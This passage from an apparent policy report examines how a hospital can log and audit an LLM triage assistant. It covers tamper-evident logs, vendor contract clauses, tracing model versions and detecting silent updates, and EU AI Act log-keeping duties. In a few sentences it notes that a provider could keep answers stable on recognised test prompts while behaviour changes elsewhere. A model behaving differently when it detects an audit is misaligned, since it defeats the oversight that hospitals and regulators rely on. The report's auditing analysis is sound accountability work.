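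The chain also cannot show that a record is missing if the software never wrote it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach the recorder. The hospital needs a separate count to find gaps. If its tablets started 1,112 conversations in a day and the vendor's log contains 1,098, 14 are missing. The vendor can also compare the tokens in its log with the model operator's bill.

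### Storage, personal data and staff time

Storage is rarely the obstacle. If the hospital group has 200,000 triage conversations in six months and each takes up 20 kilobytes, the total is about 4 gigabytes. Long retrieved documents could make the records ten times larger, but the log would still fit on an ordinary phone. The hashes add about 6 megabytes.

Personal data are harder to manage. The log contains health information, often in patients' own words, and removing the sensitive parts can destroy evidence an investigator needs, such as the fact that the man had used his inhaler four times. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls. This works only if somebody keeps the fuller records, since a hash can confirm that a text is genuine but cannot restore it.

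A deployer can delete old conversations without breaking the hash chain. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover fingerprints of the content rather than the stored text. After the retention period, the system deletes the text and logs the deletion, and the chain still verifies. Short messages could still be guessed from their fingerprints, since anyone could hash "chest pain" and look for a match. To prevent this, the software should mix a random value into each fingerprint and delete that value along with the text.

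Staff time may cost more than the computers. If clinicians reviewed 1% of the conversations at five minutes each, they would need about 167 hours every six months, or roughly a month of full-time work for one person. Someone must also know how to retrieve the records. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations, reports that most mid-sized companies had retention policies but often could not prove that the policies covered a particular AI system or that anyone knew how to retrieve its logs. This is one consultant's experience with his own clients, but a hospital can check whether it has the same problem by asking a member of staff to find a conversation from three months ago.

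### When the vendor sits between the hospital and the model

Without the vendor's help, the hospital can record only what passes through its own systems, including the patient's message (if the hospital owns the tablet), requests to its patient records, the suggestion on the screen and the nurse's action. With these records it can measure overrides and their outcomes, but it cannot explain a bad suggestion.

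The vendor could run its software in a cloud account the hospital owns. AWS delivers invocation logs only to storage in the account that made the calls, so the hospital would hold them. A vendor serving fifty hospitals from one account may refuse to maintain a separate installation for each. It could more easily send the hospital a copy of every record as the software creates it.

The vendor may object that this would reveal its system prompt. Ojewale and colleagues describe a compromise in which companies that cannot share raw logs each publish signed references and hashes. The vendor could give the hospital a hash of every prompt version and promise to disclose the text if a patient comes to harm. The hospital could then check that it had received the prompt in use that night.

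### Clauses to negotiate

Ready-made contract terms are scarce. For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act requires written agreements between system providers and their suppliers, and it envisages voluntary model terms from the AI Office. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that these terms had not yet appeared, and point to model clauses from a European community of practice on public procurement and samples from the Society for Computers & Law. A hospital could start with those but would need to check whether they cover logs.

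The export clause should list the fields by name and require the vendor to deliver them continuously, or within a few working days of a request. Continuous delivery is safer because a vendor facing a complaint has a reason to delay. The hospital should also be able to test the export once or twice a year without giving a reason.

The format clause should require structured, machine-readable files with a description of every field. PDFs or screenshots would make it difficult to analyse thousands of conversations. If the contract refers to OpenTelemetry's conventions, it should name a version, since the conventions are still in development. The export must also preserve the exact encoding the vendor used when hashing the records, because even a harmless change in spacing would make a genuine record fail the hash check.

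The logs need to outlast the contract. The vendor should hand over a complete copy, with its hashes, before deleting anything, and the hospital should confirm that it can read the files. The retention period should reflect how long patients have to complain or sue, which may be far longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. A separate contract clause should require the vendor to stop routine deletion as soon as the hospital reports a possible incident.

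Finally, the hospital needs the vendor's permission to share the log with an evaluator of its choice, since a general confidentiality clause might otherwise prevent this. The vendor can reasonably ask the evaluator to protect trade secrets, and may want to check a report for them before publication. But it should have no right to choose the questions or block unfavourable findings, because the evaluation would then no longer be independent. The hospital also needs a separate legal basis for sharing patients' data, which the vendor's consent does not provide.

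## Establishing which model version produced an output

Even a complete and unaltered log is weak evidence if nobody can tell which version of the model gave each answer. Suppose two versions handled the hospital group's 200,000 triage conversations over six months. Version A handled 120,000 and gave dangerous advice in 0.1% of them, or 120 conversations. Version B handled the other 80,000 and failed in 0.5%, or 400. Without version labels, the hospital can calculate only the pooled rate:

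(120 + 400) ÷ 200,000 = 0.26%

This figure describes neither version. If the assistant still runs on version B, the hospital will expect about 520 failures in the next 200,000 conversations but get about 1,000. It also won't know that returning to version A would prevent 800 of them.

The hospital might not be able to detect the change from the failures alone. If clinicians reviewed 1% of the conversations, they would expect to find about one failure from version A and four from version B, a gap that could easily be chance. Even a clear rise might have another cause, such as a bad flu season. An analyst who knows when version B took over can check whether the rise began that day, and whether similar patients received worse advice afterwards.

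### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that stays the same while the provider changes the version behind it. *LLM Code Smells* gives "gpt-4o" as an example of an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as a snapshot, and advises developers to request the snapshot and record it with every run.

A model alias can refer to different versions over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that "deepseek-chat", an alias the Chinese company DeepSeek has offered since May 2024, pointed to ten documented releases in turn over 19 months. If a log contains only that alias, an investigator has to work out the version from the time of the request and DeepSeek's release notes, which is possible only because DeepSeek published the changes.

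A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used identifiers without dates for fixed snapshots, so a vendor should check the provider's documentation. A vendor that uses a snapshot doesn't get improvements automatically, but for a triage assistant this is an advantage, because the vendor can test a new version before patients use it.

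### Changes behind a fixed name

A snapshot fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the output also depends on the software around the model. A provider can change its hidden instructions, its safety classifiers, how it routes requests or how much reasoning it allows. It can also run the model at lower numerical precision, storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects behaviour and that the company does not disclose against a named version and date. A new classifier that blocked messages about overdoses could be a silent update to the triage assistant, even though the weights and the model name in the log stayed the same.

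Such changes can be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and that nobody detected them for weeks. A correct model name in the log would not have shown which answers were affected.

Investigators faced the same problem after reports emerged in late 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Authorities in Europe and the United States responded. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as a fix.

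Even a documented snapshot may not behave the same way over time. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports that behaviour drifted under one Claude identifier, although Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind it. Huang treats the date of a request as part of what a study measures, so researchers should record it alongside the model name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how long fairness audits stay valid, found that providers publish dates when they replace a model in a product, but not when they change how they run an existing one. Its results for GPT-4.1 differed between two rounds of testing. An undated change could explain the difference, but the provider's documents were not enough to confirm it.

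OpenAI has provided developers with a response field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 fingerprints. They received between 37 and 223 different values for each name, including the four that were dated snapshots, and no single value accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses.

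Ristea and Mavroudis are right that such a field cannot identify a version. But the results don't show that the models' behaviour kept changing, because OpenAI does not explain exactly what the field's values mean, and they may partly distinguish servers that give equivalent answers. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and leaves it out of its newer Responses API.

The fingerprints did help match an alias to a snapshot. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 fingerprint values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the November 2024 one, which fits OpenAI's documentation. A developer who assumed the alias meant the newest snapshot would have recorded the wrong version.

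### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures what outsiders can learn about model versions and changes. It scores nine model providers on 29 questions: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It scores seven hosts on four other questions: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently.

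The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere came second with 22, but two questions did not apply to it, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
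| Safety results expressed as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can fix | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
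| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

In one sentence, the paper gives the number of providers for behaviour changes in existing versions as both three and four. On either count, most providers announce new models more reliably than they explain changes to old ones.

GPT-5 is well documented but still hard to trace. OpenAI's forty-page safety report gives results for systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the company's API offers snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not explain which snapshot produced which results, so a hospital that had recorded the snapshot it used still could not establish that the published safety figures applied to that snapshot.

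Abraham and Bucknall give only partial credit to Anthropic, the one provider that names the snapshot it evaluated. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model customers use. Customers also have to trust the model name in the response, because no provider offers a public way to verify it.

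Replicate, a model host, offers stronger identification by labeling each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeping older versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version, but must still trust Replicate to actually run it. Replicate scored 3 out of 4, as did five other hosts, so the scores do little to distinguish good practice. Together AI was the only host to disclose the numerical precision of its models.

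The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company changes its models often or secretly. Meta's API was closed to the general public for parts of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. They consulted many of the documents in May 2026, so some of the answers may be out of date.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would require providers to disclose more. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would trigger a new safety evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a classifier or system prompt would require a logged notice within a fixed period. The last rule would help the hospital most because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a difference in the answers. The numerical thresholds for the other two are only illustrative, and providers could keep their models stable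 on the test questions while behaviour changed elsewhere.

### Detecting a change from outside

Without such notices, an outsider can look for changes statistically. Asking the same question twice is not enough, because a model may answer differently by chance. When Huang sent identical prompts to GPT-5.6 Luna again after three to fourteen days, only 85.6% of the answers matched, although the model's average position across the moral dilemmas barely moved. A useful test therefore compares many answers:

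1. Before any suspected change, the tester sends a fixed set of prompts many times and stores the answers.
2. Later, the tester sends the same prompts with the same settings.
3. For each prompt, the tester compares how often each answer occurred in the two periods.
4. The tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, many times over, to find out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

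Suppose the triage assistant answered "emergency" 45 times out of 50 in March and 30 times out of 50 in June. Randomly shuffling the answers between the two months would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand attempts. Something has probably changed, although the test cannot show whether it was the model, the vendor's prompt or a classifier.

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost of such tests by choosing prompts that are unusually sensitive to changes in the model. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time. For some prompts, however, two words are almost equally likely, and a tiny change to the model can make it choose one of them consistently. The researchers found these "border inputs" by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They then collected 50 reference answers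 for each of five prompts, and needed only three new answers per prompt for each later check.

They tested the method on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts, for example by training them slightly further. The method would rank a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking a model every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best rival method that also used only the model's answers scored 61% at that cost, and came close to 90% only at $67 a year.

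The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and identified lasting changes in eight. Public release notes confirmed one of these changes. Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one, so a customer who hadn't read the notes would have been using a new model under the old name. The other seven are less certain because nobody outside the companies knows what happened.

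Eight changes in 53 endpoints is a high rate, but it may not apply to the triage assistant's model because the endpoints were mostly inexpensive. In an earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the word probabilities that some APIs return to check 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with freely downloadable weights. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included one of the snapshots for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded many fingerprints. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many fingerprint changes make little difference to the answers. When Chauvin and colleagues asked companies about suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

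The researchers also could not use border inputs on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they could not see the first word the model produced. The triage vendor would have the same problem unless it could switch off reasoning for the test.

A related test can reveal whether a reseller is supplying a cheaper model than it advertises. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from lists of letters, numbers or colours, then compare its preferences with those of a trusted copy. With 250 requests, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of four current models, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But changing the system prompt could trigger an alarm even when the model was genuine. The hospital would therefore have to compare the vendor's assistant, which has long instructions, with the assistant's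 own earlier answers rather than with the bare model.

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that accumulates evidence across repeated checks, so a tester can look at the results at any time without the extra false alarms that frequent testing creates.

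The hospital mainly wants to know whether the advice has become more dangerous, and small tests cannot show this. A border input might be a meaningless string of characters, and a change in the answer might not matter to any patient. Measuring the failure rate directly would take much more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, the hospital would need roughly 3,000 test conversations from each version, and clinicians would have to judge the advice. A more practical option is to write a few dozen cases on which the assistant is split between two urgency levels. As with border inputs, small changes to the model should alter the answers, and those differences would at least concern triage.

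None of these methods can identify which version produced an output unless someone collected reference answers beforehand. They can also fail if the provider recognises the test prompts and keeps its answers to them stable. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly. For stronger proof, they propose running the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer with a key tied to the exact configuration. This would need the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that does not yet exist at commercial scale. Testers also have to check that they are allowed to test, since many providers' terms restrict benchmarking.

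### When a provider withdraws a version

Once a provider withdraws a model snapshot, nobody outside the company can rerun a disputed request or repeat an earlier study on it. If a newer version gives different results, the cause may be an error in the first study or a change in the model.

According to *Auditing a Moving Target*, OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and about two weeks for previews. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", a generally available snapshot, on 14 January 2027, three months later. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in its documentation but not in its contract, which allows it to end the service for convenience with 30 days' notice. Models can also become unavailable without being retired, as Anthropic's Fable line was from 12 June to 1 July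 2026.

If Anthropic had announced the retirement of the triage assistant's model on the night the man with asthma arrived, his sister's complaint on day 45 would have left 15 days to rerun his conversation, and a complaint two weeks later would have left one day.

Anthropic also promises to preserve the weights of its models for as long as the company exists. This keeps a later investigation possible, but it doesn't give the vendor or the hospital any right to use the weights, and regulators would need powers of their own. Reproducing the assistant would also require the vendor's log and the provider's classifiers and routing rules.

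A cloud host sometimes keeps a model available for a while after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Outputs from a host may differ from those of the developer's API, however, because the host may apply different filters or run the model at a different precision. Azure, for instance, adds content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

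The vendor should therefore use the notice period to run a fixed set of triage cases several times each on both the old and the new version, and store the answers with the log. It should also rerun any conversation that is already the subject of a complaint. These records would not be enough to answer every later question, but they would still show how the two versions differed once the old one was no longer available.

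Evaluations also need an end date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. For the triage assistant, those assumptions should include the snapshot, the vendor's prompt and the host. Otherwise the hospital might rely on an evaluation of version A for 80,000 conversations with version B.

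## Working out who must keep logs under the EU AI Act

A hospital without a logging clause in its contract still gets some protection from the EU AI Act, which requires certain companies and their customers to keep logs for at least six months. But each must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and several companies control different parts of the triage assistant's logs.

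The Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, amended in July 2026 by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints several of the amended articles. Guides that predate the amendment give the wrong dates, but the amendment did not change Article 19, which sets the main log-keeping duty for the companies that sell these systems.

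The "provider" with these duties under the Act is the system provider, here the software vendor, not the model provider. A hospital that built its own assistant would be both provider and deployer, and would have both sets of duties.

### Which systems the duties cover

The logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and, in point 5(d), "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It can also be high-risk under EU product law, if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale.

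From here on, this report assumes that the triage assistant is high-risk because of the list. If it might also count as a medical device, the vendor should plan for the earlier of the two deadlines. For regulated products, the amended Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties if product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. It can limit duties under Articles 12, 13, 19 and 25, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26 or the monitoring duty under Article 72.

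A vendor could claim an exemption under Article 6(3), which covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision. That would be hard to argue for software that tells a nurse a patient can wait an hour. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and under EU data protection law profiling includes assessing somebody's health by automated means. A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities if they ask.

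Most general chatbots fall outside these duties. The duties depend on the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company that sells a chatbot for general purposes, and doesn't offer it for triage or any other high-risk use, has no duty under Article 12 to build in logging and none under Article 19 to keep logs. A person who asks the chatbot about a wheeze at home has no duties either, because the Act exempts personal use.

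If the hospital group instead sets up a general chatbot to sort arriving patients, it becomes the system's provider under Article 25(1)(c), because it has given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original company then has to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. If the chatbot's terms of use include that restriction, the hospital group could have all of a provider's duties but very few of the records.

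### The dates now in force

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Without the amendment, the duties for listed uses would have begun six days later. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment delayed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products.

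| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is a regulated product or a safety component of one | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly on or after that date |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

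The third row matters most to a hospital that already uses an assistant. If the vendor put the assistant on the market in 2026 and never significantly changes its design, Article 111(2) may exempt it from the logging duties indefinitely. But the exemption may not last long for software built on a hosted model, because the model provider will eventually retire the model and the vendor will have to replace it. The Act doesn't settle whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design. There seems to be a strong case that switching to a different family of models does, but only a weak case that a minor update to the same model does.

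It is also unclear whether the rule for public authorities covers hospitals, because the Act does not define "public authority". Article 27, on assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, uses the wider phrase "bodies governed by public law" and also covers private companies that provide public services. The difference in wording suggests that a publicly owned hospital is not automatically a public authority. Rather than wait for a court to decide, a hospital can ask for logging in its contract.

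### From recording to keeping

Under Article 12, the vendor must build the system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: noticing that the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, helping the vendor monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

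datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog, describes Article 12 as requiring a system that records events automatically. The wording is slightly weaker, since a system could "allow for" recording while the recording is switched off. A vendor that delivered its triage assistant in that state would have trouble explaining how the log served any of the three purposes. Still, the hospital should check the setting, because Articles 19 and 26 protect only logs that the system has actually generated.

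Article 13 requires the vendor to supply instructions for use, which must describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that let the hospital collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on the hospital in almost the same words.

Under Article 26(5), the hospital must also monitor the assistant according to the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think the assistant presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must stop using the assistant and tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products). If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor, and then the authority.

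Article 72 gives the vendor a wider duty to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the assistant's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can tell whether the assistant still complies with the Act. Vendors must write a plan for this monitoring, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to publish guidance that includes a template. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template by February 2026.

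The Act requires technical documentation to be kept for much longer than logs. Under Article 18, the vendor must keep this documentation, which must include a description of relevant changes to the system, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Someone investigating the triage assistant in its third year may therefore learn which versions the vendor released and how it tested them, but have no record of what any version told a patient.

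### What counts as control

The Act does not define control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* pairs the article with recital 81 of the preamble, but that recital is about quality management and doesn't mention logs. A narrow reading would cover only logs that a company stores itself. A broader reading would cover any log that the company can retrieve and decide when to delete, even if someone else owns the computers it is stored on.

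The broader reading fits better with how companies store data. It would be strange if a vendor could escape the duty by renting storage from a cloud company. The same reasoning should cover conversations that OpenAI stores for the vendor, because the vendor can read them and decides when to delete them. But the vendor doesn't control the abuse-monitoring log on any sensible reading, because it can neither retrieve the log nor prevent its deletion.

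The hospital does not control a log if someone else can end its access to it. If the hospital can view past conversations on a dashboard but the vendor can delete them, the vendor has the stronger claim to be in control. If the contract entitles the hospital to export every conversation on request, it is less clear who is in control, and each could assume the other is keeping the log. Once the hospital has downloaded a copy, it plainly controls that copy and must keep it.

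The condition is reasonable because nobody can keep a record they don't control, but it also lets a company reduce its duty by arranging to hold fewer records. If the vendor sends each record to the hospital and keeps no copy, it has little left to preserve under Article 19. That might suit the hospital, but an arrangement in which neither of them receives the records is worse.

The vendor has a duty to keep logs, but it doesn't control the records on the model's servers: the hidden reasoning, the full classifier results and the routing decisions behind each answer. The model provider controls those records but has no duty under Article 19, because it supplied a component and isn't the provider of the triage system. A cloud host that runs the model is in the same position. None of the three breaks the Act if the records are deleted after 30 days or never stored.

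The model provider has other duties because its model is a general-purpose AI model. It must give the vendor documentation, which Punzi and colleagues, who studied companies that build recruitment systems on other firms' models, describe as high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The fuller technical documentation goes only to the AI Office and national authorities. Even that version would describe the model in general and would not include a record of what happened to one patient's request.

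This gap can be avoided in two ways, both of which give the duty to keep logs and the records themselves to the same company. A company that builds both the model and the high-risk system is the system's provider and also has the server records, so Article 19 applies to it directly. A vendor can also run a freely downloadable model on its own servers and control everything they record, though for a small vendor this means more work and perhaps a weaker model.

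Similarly, the vendor has to evaluate the assistant's performance under Article 72, but only the hospital knows which patients deteriorated. Article 26(6) covers only logs that the assistant generates, so it doesn't apply to patient records. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires the hospital to inform the vendor "where relevant". Apart from reporting risks and serious incidents, the hospital could probably withhold its outcome data, and the vendor would then have to monitor the assistant without knowing whether its triage advice was right.

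### Whether Articles 13 and 25(4) close the gap

Article 13 requires the vendor to describe to the hospital how to collect, store and interpret the logs, but not to provide the logs themselves. Datenschutz notizen therefore slightly overstates the duty when it says the vendor must "hand over the keys". A vendor that stores everything on its own servers might also argue that the system has no mechanism for deployers to collect logs, so it has nothing relevant to describe.

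The hospital's best reply is that, under Article 12, one purpose of the logging is to let deployers monitor the system, and a hospital can hardly monitor an assistant without seeing its log. This is a good argument for giving the hospital some access, but a weaker one for giving it every conversation, since a vendor might meet the need with monthly figures and a list of errors. Whatever Article 13 requires, the vendor cannot hand over records it never received from the model provider.

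Article 25(4) requires the vendor and any company supplying a model, tool, service or component for the high-risk system to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers that publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

At first sight this closes the gap, but the reasoning can run in a circle:

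1. The supplier must provide what the vendor needs to meet its own duties.
2. Under Article 19, the vendor's duty covers only logs that the vendor controls.
3. The vendor doesn't control the records on the model's servers.
4. So the vendor can meet Article 19 without those records, and the supplier has no need to provide them.

The vendor should therefore base its request on its other duties. It must build a system whose logs help to reveal dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and it must monitor the assistant's performance for as long as the assistant is in use. The vendor can't do either properly if the model provider switches models or changes a safety classifier without telling it. Article 25(4) gives the vendor a strong claim to notice of such changes, a reliable version name for every answer, and help after an incident. Its claim to a permanent copy of the hidden reasoning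 is much weaker, because it could probably monitor the assistant's mistakes without one.

A vendor with a good legal claim still depends on its supplier's cooperation. Punzi and colleagues note that large model companies hold most of the technical knowledge and bargaining power, and that confidentiality and trade secrets restrict what vendors can learn. A model provider could argue that its standard terms already are the written agreement. Template contract terms from the AI Office might help vendors, but the Office hasn't published any and the Act doesn't require it to.

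The hospital isn't a party to this agreement and gets no rights under Article 25(4). If the vendor accepts poor terms, the hospital may not find out until it needs the records. Articles 13 and 25(4) together make some of the missing information available, mostly about versions and changes, but they don't oblige anyone to preserve the model operator's record of a particular conversation.

### Six months and data protection law

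Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, "of at least six months". People often quote only the six-month minimum. For a triage assistant, six months may be too short, since patients can complain or sue later than that. A vendor that deletes everything after six months is relying on the minimum and ignoring the requirement that the period suit the system's purpose.

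Other law can also change the minimum, because both articles apply "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, particularly data protection law. A national rule on health records could require a longer period, while the GDPR could require a shorter one for some material. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the GDPR in place.

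The GDPR doesn't routinely override the six-month statutory minimum. As datenschutz notizen explains, that minimum supports an organisation's case that it needs to keep the logs for that long, although the organisation still has to consider how sensitive the data are. This argument works only for logs the organisation is obliged to keep. A hospital that wants to keep the patients' messages in a triage log for three years can't justify this by the six-month minimum alone. It would have to explain why it needs them for that long, for example because patients can still sue, and restrict who may read them.

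The same issue arises if the man with asthma asks the hospital to erase his messages after two months. If the messages belong in the log, the hospital can answer that the Act obliges it to keep them. That answer is less convincing if the Act requires only a record that a conversation took place.

### Full text or metadata

Article 12 requires a record of "events", and it isn't clear whether these include what the patient typed. It might be enough to log metadata, such as times, version names, error codes and the urgency level the assistant assigned. Lawyers can defend either reading, and no authority has had to enforce one because the duties don't yet apply.

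One argument that metadata is enough comes from the rule on biometric identification, which expressly requires the system to log certain input data. This suggests that the general rule does not. The GDPR also encourages collecting less data, especially about health. A vendor could log only that a conversation took place, which version of the system answered and how urgent the case was, and argue that it had recorded every event.

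The case for logging full text also rests on Article 12. The biometric list is a minimum for one kind of system, so it doesn't show that less than full text is enough for others. For those, Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The triage assistant's purpose is to judge how urgent a patient's description is. Metadata would show that it told a man to wait an hour, but not that he had used his inhaler four times, so nobody could tell from the metadata that the advice was dangerous.

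Published guidance tends towards the fuller record, without giving reasons for it. The definition of logs in datenschutz notizen includes "relevant data inputs". Punzi and colleagues list questions for companies that want to comply with Article 12, and one example they give of suitable evidence is a mechanism that captures inputs, outputs and metadata.

The case for keeping full text is stronger for a system that works through conversation than for software that processes numbers, where a few recorded values may be enough to reproduce the whole decision. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping the fuller records under tighter access, which would satisfy either reading if both parts of the log are kept for the required period. A hospital should require the full text in its contract so that its access doesn't depend on which reading prevails.

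### The logging standards are unfinished

Technical standards should eventually answer some of these questions, especially harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Following one is voluntary, but a vendor that doesn't must describe its own solution in detail.

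The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging capabilities and how to organise the information. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects that work to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that this division follows a 1991 agreement under which the international and European bodies avoid writing the same standard twice.

In June 2026, Smith reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. The catalogue entries in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still list the international standard as a final draft. EN 18286, a standard for quality management under the Act, is already available. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reported its British publication in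 July. It can help a vendor organise its record-keeping but doesn't specify what belongs in the log.

The table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, gives an idea of what vendors will have to do. It has sections on choosing which events to log, reviewing that choice, storage and retention, privacy, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a separate heading for "input data". This slightly supports the metadata reading, though the general sections may well require inputs too.

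According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users or surroundings. That distinction would help an investigator separate the effects of a new model version from those of a bad flu season.

The European draft also depends on the international logging standard, the quality standard and a separate draft on risk management. A delay to any of these could delay the whole set, and vendors have until December 2027. In late November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission over the openness of the process for developing the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

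A hospital buying an assistant today can ask the vendor to adopt the final standards when they appear. The hospital still needs its own list of log fields in the contract, because a standard that covers every kind of AI system may not require all the fields a triage investigation needs.

### The triage assistant, party by party

The table assumes that the vendor built the assistant on a hosted model and put it on the market for a listed use after 2 December 2027.

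| Party | Duty under the Act | Record it has | Contract term needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (system provider) | Build in logging, explain it, keep logs it controls for at least six months, monitor performance | Messages, answers, prompts, retrieved documents and version names | From the hospital: outcomes and overrides, in a form that protects patients |
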